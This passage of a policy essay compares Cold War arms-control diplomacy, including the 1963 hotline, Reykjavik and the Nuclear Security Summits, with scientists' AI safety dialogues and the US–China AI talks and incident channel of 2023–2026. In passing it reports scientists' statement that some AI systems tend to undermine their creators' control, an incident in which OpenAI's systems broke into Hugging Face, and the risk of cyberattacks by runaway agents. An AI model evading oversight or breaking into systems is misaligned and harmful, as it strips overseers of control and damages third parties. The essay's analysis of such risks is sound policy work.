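| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, the governance scholar Xue Lan | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks or the building of weapons of mass destruction |
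| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, the former Irish president Mary Robinson | International emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Russell, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying | Compulsory safety checks, red lines that others can verify, and AI that is safe by design |

In Shanghai the scientists also stated that some existing AI systems had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Sixteen months earlier in Beijing, the group had called for a ban on developing systems that could deceive their creators. On a strict reading, developers had crossed this red line by the scientists' own account. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably crossed the red line on cyberattacks. No international body had the authority to rule on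 either case.

The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Many of the same people were involved in a related exchange in Singapore on 18–19 May 2026. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 steering committee members, eight of whom had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Another member, Lee Wan Sie, works for Singapore's media and technology regulator, so this exchange had a closer link to a government.

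The best evidence that governments paid attention comes from China. The scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. According to the organisers, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", which is not a commitment to any policy. In Venice the scientists presented their proposals to a group of policymakers, of whom the organisers name only Robinson, who had left office long before. The scientists seem to have had better access in China than in the United States, much as Soviet scientists found it easier than Western ones to reach their leaders.

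It is harder to find a government that adopted the text. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter by a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reports that China released an action plan on AI governance with detailed safety proposals at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The scientists had met alongside the same conference, but their new statement came within days of the plan, too late to have shaped it. Officials could have drawn on the earlier statements, though many other people were making similar proposals by then. Concordia AI cited the Beijing red lines as a model for governments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but that does not show that any government adopted them.

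Similar demands have attracted wider support since. More than 300 prominent figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, have backed *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, a call for international red lines launched during the UN General Assembly in 2025, but serving leaders would have to negotiate such rules. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. They argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not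 show that AI threatens human survival.

The scientists' dialogues have not yet produced a proposal as specific as the black box. The six scientists in 1962 proposed a particular instrument, so governments could argue about its cost, how many to install and whether someone could tamper with it. A call for "verifiable" red lines doesn't specify what an inspector would measure. The Venice request for research on verification is probably more useful to a negotiator than the bans proposed in Beijing, because neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a ban that it cannot check.

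### American and Chinese experts

Other track-two talks on AI have attracted less attention. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on their seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security. They discuss why such contacts should continue despite the rivalry between the United States and China, and both countries' concern about cyberattacks and biological risks that AI could worsen. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also convenes track-two dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a notice about the scientific review of the same name.

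When that dialogue began, most politicians had never used a chatbot, so the participants had years to get to know each other before their governments urgently needed to talk. By September 2026 the governments were discussing their incident channel, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Private experts may well have helped prepare for these talks, but the incidents that summer would have given both governments a reason to talk anyway. A draft of the notification procedure from before the official proposal would be good evidence for the experts' claim, because historians could compare the two texts.

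### Davos and Bilderberg

The World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation, holds its annual meeting in Davos each January. Around 60 heads of state or government attend, along with hundreds of company heads. The theme in 2025 was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", and much of the programme dealt with AI. Trump, who had just returned to office, spoke by video that year. He came in person in 2026, as did Emmanuel Macron of France, Friedrich Merz of Germany and Mark Carney of Canada.

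Participants at Davos have discussed the long-term effects of AI more openly than those at most official summits. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind held a public session on what happens after AI matches human abilities in general. Hassabis said that a slower pace would be better for society. Amodei would also have preferred more time but thought an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce because rival countries were building the same technology.

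Two days later Elon Musk told Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that AI might be smarter than any human within about a year. He also said that robots would eventually outnumber people and that ageing was a solvable problem. One conversation at Davos did therefore cover automation, longer lives and superintelligence, but it was between two businessmen.

The Davos meeting issues no communiqué, so any results come from what people do there or afterwards. In 1988 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey used it to ease a dispute that had brought their countries close to war. In January 2026 Trump dropped a threat to impose tariffs on several European countries over Greenland after meeting Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, in Davos. The meeting has produced no comparable result on AI. Both disputes were urgent and between people with the authority to settle them, and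 Trump and Rutte could easily have met somewhere else.

Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that executives at Davos "networked" while more than 800 researchers from 65 countries worked on AI safety at a conference in Paris. The comparison is a little unfair, since neither group could bind a government and the executives control the companies that would have to change.

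Bilderberg is smaller and much more private. About 130 people from Europe and North America meet for a few days each year under the Chatham House Rule. The organisers publish the participants' names and a short list of topics. In Stockholm in June 2025, the topics included "AI, Deterrence and National Security" and "Depopulation and Migration", and the guests included Rutte and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland. The first topic suggests an interest in AI as a military matter. The second is about population size, which has little to do with people living to 150. The titles don't show whether anyone discussed superintelligence or what they concluded.

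Claims about Bilderberg's influence are hard to check because outsiders have no minutes to compare them with. Étienne Davignon, then its chairman, said in 2009 that its debates had helped create the euro, because people whose governments opposed the currency had to listen and give real arguments. This is a plausible account of how private discussion can help, but a chairman would want to believe it.

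### The benefits and costs of privacy

People at a private meeting can say things that would cause trouble if published. An American scientist could admit that Washington was asking for more inspections than it needed, and a Soviet scientist that three were too few, without having to defend the remark in public. Such meetings matter most when governments are barely speaking, because someone has to find out what the other side might accept before a leader risks proposing it.

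The same openness makes these meetings useful for gathering intelligence. Former US officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way. The Pugwash conferences continued despite suspicions of espionage throughout the Cold War, probably because each side thought it was learning enough to justify attending.

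Privacy also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If the head of an AI company persuades a minister over dinner to abandon a safety rule, the public may never learn why. This is a bigger worry at Davos and Bilderberg than it was at Pugwash, because their guests include people with a large financial interest in what governments decide.

Narrow invitation lists are easier to defend for some subjects than for others. A few specialists can work out whether someone could tamper with a sealed instrument, and a hundred more people would not help much. Computer scientists can estimate which jobs machines will soon be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how to share the gains from automation fairly, and the workers who might lose their jobs are rarely invited.

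Organisers can avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing the proposals while keeping secret who said what. The six scientists' idea became public soon enough for a member of parliament to question Macmillan about it that autumn. The AI scientists also publish their statements, but their accounts of the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai do not name the officials who received them. They could identify the ministries and publish any replies a year later. Outsiders could then check whether a government had acted, without learning what anyone said at the meetings.

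## Meetings of two rival leaders: Reykjavik in 1986 and the US–China talks on AI

The sealed seismic stations that scientists proposed at Pugwash in 1962 needed the approval of Kennedy and Khrushchev, who never agreed to install them. When the leaders of two rival powers meet directly, they can make such agreements themselves. These meetings are also riskier, because each leader may agree to something that their own officials and allies haven't examined. American and Soviet leaders met this way throughout the Cold War, as American and Chinese leaders have to discuss AI since 2023.

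### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other, because officials had to encode, send, decode and translate every message. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which offered a way out, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full, and a harsher message arrived before the Americans had answered the first. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he announced it over Moscow radio, partly because a broadcast was faster than a telegram.

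The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters, machines that type out text sent over a wire, rather than the red telephone shown in films. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and translated what it received. The designers preferred text because people can mishear a voice or answer it in anger, while a written message gives them time to think. Each government supplied the code tapes for its own messages, so neither had to show the other its best encryption. Operators tested the line every hour.

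Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that morning. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled that the line still ended at the Pentagon, so technicians had to connect it to the White House in a hurry. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, and Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the line to tell Kosygin why they were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. The two sides remained hostile. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer.

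The 1963 memorandum said only that the line was for use in "time of emergency", without defining an emergency, though a technical annex described the circuits and equipment in detail. The two governments agreed on specific triggers for contact in a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of war. They also promised advance notice of some missile launches.

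### Reykjavik, 11–12 October 1986

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had met once before Reykjavik, in Geneva in 1985. In September 1986 Gorbachev suggested a quick meeting in Iceland or London, and the two governments announced it on 30 September, 11 days before it began. Officials had no time to negotiate a draft, so the leaders arrived without one. The Americans expected to plan a later summit in Washington, but Gorbachev brought a complete set of proposals and wanted them accepted as a package.

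On the first night, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, worked until morning. They agreed on limits for long-range weapons and on a rule for counting the bombs carried by aircraft. The next day the leaders nearly reached a deal on intermediate-range missiles, which could hit targets in Europe or Asia but not cross the Atlantic.

| Subject | Gorbachev's opening offer | Where the talks stood on Sunday | What happened later |
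|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range weapons | Cut them by half | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | The same two ceilings in a 1991 treaty |
| Intermediate-range missiles | None in Europe | None in Europe, and 100 warheads each elsewhere | None anywhere, under the 1987 treaty |
| Missile defence | Tests only in laboratories for ten years | No agreement | No new limit, and the United States left the existing treaty in 2002 |

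The Americans then proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and the Soviets proposed eliminating all long-range nuclear weapons, including those on bombers. According to the American notes, Reagan said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied that they could do that.

The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme Reagan had started in 1983 to develop ways of shooting down missiles, partly from space. Gorbachev wanted to confine its tests to laboratories for ten years. Reagan wanted to test outside laboratories, which he believed the 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed. He had also promised Americans not to give up the programme.

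Gorbachev had a reason to tie cuts in warheads to missile defence. A defence that could stop 90 warheads would hardly matter against 6,000, since 5,910 would get through. If both sides had cut their forces to 100, only ten would get through, so deep cuts would make even a poor defence valuable. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even share equipment for dairies.

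Neither leader would give way on the word "laboratories". They left on Sunday evening looking grim, with no agreement and no date for another meeting. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, looked disappointed when he spoke to reporters, and much of the press called the summit a failure.

### The treaty of 1987

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev offered to settle intermediate-range missiles separately from the rest of his package. He had learned at Reykjavik that Reagan would not trade SDI away. Soviet scientists were also arguing that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system cheaply, for example with decoys. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, said publicly that arms cuts should not wait for an agreement on SDI.

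In July 1987 Gorbachev dropped the plan for each side to keep 100 warheads outside Europe. This made compliance easier to check, because finding a single missile would now prove a violation, whereas inspectors would have had to count them all to enforce a limit of 100. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors from each side watched missiles being destroyed and were permanently stationed outside one of the other's factories.

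The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Judged by what governments agreed and carried out, it still has one of the best records of any arms agreement, because for more than a decade each government could verify the other's compliance.

### Did Reykjavik succeed?

Reykjavik was arguably a success because each leader learned what the other would accept. Years of formal talks had not revealed this, because negotiators had instructions to protect their positions. The overnight session supports this view, since the ceilings and the rule for counting bombers that Nitze and Akhromeyev worked out there both went into the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons.

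The claim that the summit produced the 1987 treaty is weaker. Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and Gorbachev had accepted this for Europe in January 1986, nine months before the summit. The Soviet economy also gave him strong reasons to limit military spending. He might have reached the same deal through ordinary diplomacy, perhaps a year or two later. If he had kept the missile deal tied to the rest of his package in 1987, historians would probably remember Reykjavik as a missed chance.

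The thin preparation was also dangerous. Reagan proposed abolishing ballistic missiles without asking his military chiefs, who told him later that month that it would carry high risks. NATO's members had no say in the offer, though the alliance relied on American nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. Margaret Thatcher flew to the United States in November to get assurances about Britain's nuclear deterrent. If Gorbachev had dropped his demand that missile defense tests stay in laboratories, Reagan would have gone home with an agreement that his allies and the Senate might well have rejected.

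So the benefits came from what officials did with the weekend's results over the next five years. They had a forum in Geneva where they could keep negotiating, weapons they could count, and two leaders who stayed in office long enough to sign an agreement.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had much less earlier negotiation to build on than Reagan and Gorbachev when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Their governments had never held official talks devoted to AI. The leaders agreed to start such talks, which gave officials a mandate, but did not tell them what to achieve.

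American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the delegations. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

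Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. China's technical ministries also took part, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that they only had a supporting role. It adds that China treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations, as it had earlier talks on climate, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Brookings says the meeting focused on military uses of AI. If so, it is odd that the American statement names no defence ministry on either side.

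The two governments issued no joint statement. They later agreed to hold a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it did not take place while Biden was president.

Biden and Xi made one substantive agreement on AI. At their last meeting before Biden left office, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the main change was that China affirmed it too, though neither government offered the other a way to verify it.

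The sentence also covers less than it seems to, because it doesn't limit how AI can influence the person making the decision. If an AI system warns a commander of incoming missiles and recommends a launch within five minutes, a human still decides, but relies almost entirely on the system's output. Banning AI from the whole chain of warning and command would prevent this, but a commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University calls a complete ban unrealistic and says that both sides should also consider the benefits. It recommends looking for red lines that both could accept. The Lima sentence might be the first, since almost nobody wants a computer to start a nuclear war, but it would be harder to agree on what information and advice AI may give commanders.

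Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest. The talks also depended heavily on who was president. One of the people who briefed the incoming Trump team urged it to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested, according to The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

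### Beijing in May and Washington in September

Anthropic's Mythos model, introduced in spring 2026, changed Trump's approach. Its abilities alarmed both governments, and The Times reported that their officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called the gap of more than two years since the Geneva talks "remarkable", given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents it was causing.

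Both governments gave the AI talks to their trade negotiators, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

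US and Chinese trade teams discussed AI just before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, words diplomats usually use for such talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

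The leaders themselves were further apart. On 24 September, the day of their main talks, Trump wrote that super intelligence (by which he meant AI in general) would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Trump's claim that China agreed doesn't fit well with Xi's opening remarks that day. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported. He could have meant that each government should do this at home, in which case both statements would be true.

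### The American and Chinese texts

The two governments published separate lists of results and no joint statement. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which match almost sentence for sentence.

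| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording and each side then used its own term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and does not mention the agreement on "SI" that the White House announced. The difference is mostly harmless while both terms mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble if American law later reserved "SI" for systems far beyond human ability. A channel for "SI incidents" would then exclude almost all of today's systems, which a channel for "AI incidents" would cover.

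The dates also differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one. Both texts call the meeting the "next" exchange, which suggests that the trade teams' conversation in September counted as the first.

Neither text limits what either country may build or commits them to sharing test results. Washington, at least, left these out deliberately. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A few days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The American position is more consistent than it looks, because the administration will exchange information with China and warn it of accidents but won't accept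 joint rules.

The Chinese list also includes an agreement that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This could matter for AI because, if an AI system caused an incident between warships or aircraft, officers would probably need the military line before the other one.

### Shenzhen in November

By October officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).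 He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". Six days later the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Neither leader mentioned AI in the opening remarks reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi said that relations had remained generally stable and that Trump's efforts would "go down in history". Trump talked about trade, American farmers, Iran and oil shipments, and told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

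Trump told NBC in an interview afterwards that he and Xi had discussed SI, that both were very interested in it, and that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That headline goes further than Trump did, since he said only that they thought guardrails were a good idea, not that they had agreed to build any. The same day, Trump said that he opposed strong rules to control or suppress SI and would not allow them.

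At Reykjavik, the two leaders could not agree on the word "laboratories" because both knew exactly what it would rule out. In Shenzhen, a minimum guardrail could have meant anything from a shared list of dangerous tests to a ban on AI that copies itself, so neither leader had anything specific to refuse. Trump's statement is still a change from September, when he wanted to leave things as they were. If he repeats it in writing, officials will at least have a reason to propose a definition of the guardrail.

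It is unclear whether the November exchange promised in September took place. The leaders talked about AI in November, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so both governments could reasonably claim to have kept the promise. But by early December, neither seems to have announced a separate session for officials with a date, participant list or agenda. Two presidents can't do the work Bessent described in a few minutes, because comparing ways to test a model takes specialists and probably several days.

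### What the incident channel still lacks

The two countries were also still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Neither government had publicly named an office to run it. Bessent led the negotiations, but a treasury secretary does not normally run a centre staffed around the clock. The State Department already has one, which has exchanged arms-control notices with Moscow since 1988 and could be a model.

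Nobody has published a list of triggers either. American officials have spoken of "serious" incidents, which is no more precise than the "emergency" of 1963. As Berkowitz noted, it was also unclear in September what one government would tell the other.

The vagueness is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Kosygin didn't need a definition to know that a war in the Middle East was an emergency. With AI, a company will often notice the problem first and may not know for days how serious it is. It isn't clear, for example, whether Washington would have owed Beijing a warning when OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since Hugging Face is an American company but people all over the world use its platform. If such incidents required a warning, the channel could carry messages every week, and officials might start to ignore them. Otherwise, the line might go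 unused for years and fail when somebody needs it. Hourly tests solved that second problem in 1963 and would be easy to copy.

A government may also prefer to keep quiet, because an alert would reveal to a rival that something went wrong, and perhaps which company's model failed and how. The Soviet Union said nothing to its neighbours about the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout. Within months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires states to give early notice of accidents that could spread significant radiation across a border. They could write a similar rule for AI, based on harm in the other country instead of the type of system involved. However, other countries can measure radiation from abroad, so they will probably catch a government that hides a nuclear accident. They may not recognise an AI accident, because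 a cyberattack by a runaway AI agent may look like an ordinary one.

That resemblance is the best argument for having the channel. A Tsinghua University scholar cited in *China, US launch AI dialogue* warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Johnson faced a similar risk of being misunderstood when he sent aircraft towards the *Liberty*, and a short message was enough to explain them. A government that said its AI had attacked a power grid by accident would be harder to believe, so its message would need to include technical evidence that the other side could check quickly.

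A phone line between governments also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to treat contact in a crisis as something to grant when relations are good, while the Americans see it as most useful when relations are bad. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The balloon episode supports this argument, since having a number to call was not enough to get an answer.

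### A first step, or talk between competitors

Supporters of the talks claim few achievements so far. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued its working groups because they could stop disputes from growing. R. David Edelman, who has spent years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust. In China Daily, an expert named Teng points out that Washington and Moscow reduced nuclear risks together while competing fiercely. He would limit cooperation to shared concerns such as AI-enabled crime, attacks by non-state groups and the safety testing of models.

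The Cold War comparison is fair for the hotline, which needed very little trust, but weaker for limits on AI. The 1987 treaty succeeded because inspectors could find and count missiles, but there is no agreed way yet to inspect an AI model or prove that a company has stopped training one.

Sceptics can argue that the dialogue lets the two leaders look responsible while they continue to compete over AI, and that the chip limits announced three days before Shenzhen reflect American policy more accurately than the talks do. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". Trump had said that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

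Experts disagree about whether the chip limits damage the safety talks. Triolo argues, in a post quoted by Domino Theory, that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and theft will make technical discussions harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby goes further and would consider loosening the controls in exchange for an agreement on AI safety. This would give China something it badly wants, but chips can't easily be taken back once delivered, and a safety promise without verification can be broken in secret.

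Events so far suggest that the talks can continue despite the controls. Xi met Trump three days after the new limits and, by Trump's account, they discussed AI. Similarly, in 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded the limits of an earlier, unratified arms treaty six weeks after Reykjavik, but the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles continued and led to a signed treaty.

The sceptics are right that nothing agreed in 2026 slows either country down, but the incident channel was never meant to do that and would be worth having even if the race got faster. The two governments' failure to finish it is harder to excuse. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had a working hotline ten weeks after signing the memorandum. Ten weeks after the Washington summit, nobody had announced that the AI channel was open. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in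 Miami, where they could name the offices at each end of the channel without settling anything about chips or guardrails.

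## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

The leaders of about 50 countries met four times between 2010 and 2016 to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. These Nuclear Security Summits are the closest precedent for the AI summits, which were also a series of leaders' meetings about one technological danger. The nuclear summits had too many participants, with too many differences, for the kind of bargaining that Reagan and Gorbachev tried at Reykjavik, so each government chose its own promises. Some were specific enough for outsiders to check.

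### Material that someone could steal

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is classed as highly enriched when the share reaches 20%, though weapon designers prefer about 90%. The low-enriched fuel in most power stations cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Making HEU or plutonium takes large, expensive plants, so a terrorist group would almost certainly have to steal the material or buy it after someone else had stolen it.

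The world had roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material, according to the White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016). Most of it belonged to military programmes, but during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union had also supplied friendly countries with research reactors fuelled by highly enriched uranium (HEU). More than 50 countries had some of the material at one time, and many guarded it poorly. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) cites 16 confirmed cases between 1993 and 2014 in which HEU or plutonium turned up outside authorised control. None involved enough for a bomb, but some sellers offered what they had as a sample of a larger stock.

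In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama called for an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and promised a summit. Laura Holgate's team prepared the meetings for the White House. In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, she writes that the team wanted leaders there because experts already knew how to protect the material, but governments lacked the will to make hard and often expensive decisions. Giving up a reactor's fuel can involve a university, several ministries and a foreign supplier, so a head of government could help to settle the matter, as at Bonn in 1978.

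The Americans invited countries that together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. They kept the group small enough for a real discussion and worked outside the UN to avoid its negotiating procedures. Some of the countries left out were annoyed. Iranian officials said that uninvited countries would not be bound by the outcome and announced a rival conference in Tehran, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit.

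### The four meetings

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* records who attended and what each summit added.

| Summit | Countries attending | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 12–13 April 2010 | 47, of which 38 sent their head of state or government | A work plan and the first national pledges |
| Seoul, 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | Joint pledges by groups of countries |
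| The Hague, 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | An emergency exercise for leaders |
| Washington, 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52, without Russia | Action plans for five existing organisations and initiatives |

The agenda grew at later summits. The Seoul summit took place a year after the Fukushima reactor accident in Japan, so leaders discussed how safety and security overlap. They also discussed radioactive sources such as the cobalt used in hospitals, which cannot explode but could contaminate a city centre if used in a "dirty bomb". In an exercise at The Hague, leaders had to work out how they would respond to the loss of a radioactive device. In *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*, Sethi (2020) counts this exercise among the summits' main innovations.

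### How countries made their pledges

At each summit the participants agreed on a communiqué by consensus, so any government could weaken the text. The Seoul communiqué, for example, encouraged countries "in a position to do so" to announce by the end of 2013 voluntary steps to use less highly enriched uranium, and a country could do nothing by saying it was not in such a position.

National pledges made up for some of this weakness. The organisers expected each leader to bring at least one, which they called a "house gift", and no other country had to approve it. Beforehand, American diplomats visited governments to suggest pledges and offer technical help. Each country reported on what it had done at the next summit, two years later, so a leader who had promised to remove uranium knew when the others would expect to hear about it.

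From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", which let willing governments go further than the communiqué without waiting for everyone else. At the 2014 summit, 35 countries promised to meet the aims of voluntary security guidelines from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, and to let foreign experts review their arrangements periodically. Bunn and colleagues consider this pledge perhaps the summit's most important result. China and India joined it in 2016, but Russia and Pakistan never signed.

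### Ukraine's uranium

Ukraine inherited highly enriched uranium (HEU) from Soviet research programmes, and the United States tried unsuccessfully for nearly two decades to have it removed. Ukraine made a tentative move in 2008 but did not follow through, according to the Ploughshares Fund's *Ukraine agrees to give up stockpile*. The United States then made action a condition of Ukraine's attendance at the first summit, and Pomper (2016), in *Nuclear Materials*, credits this with removing the last political obstacles in Kyiv. Ukraine's security council approved the removal on 6 April 2010, six days before the summit opened, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010).

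President Viktor Yanukovych promised to remove half of the material by the end of 2010 and the rest before the Seoul summit. The White House's *Ukraine Highly Enriched Uranium Removal* (2012) lists the shipments to Russia, which was to dilute the uranium:

| Date | Amount | From |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | 56 kg of used fuel | Kyiv |
| December 2010 | 51 kg of fresh material | Kharkiv, Sevastopol and Kyiv |
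| March 2012 | 128 kg | The two remaining sites |

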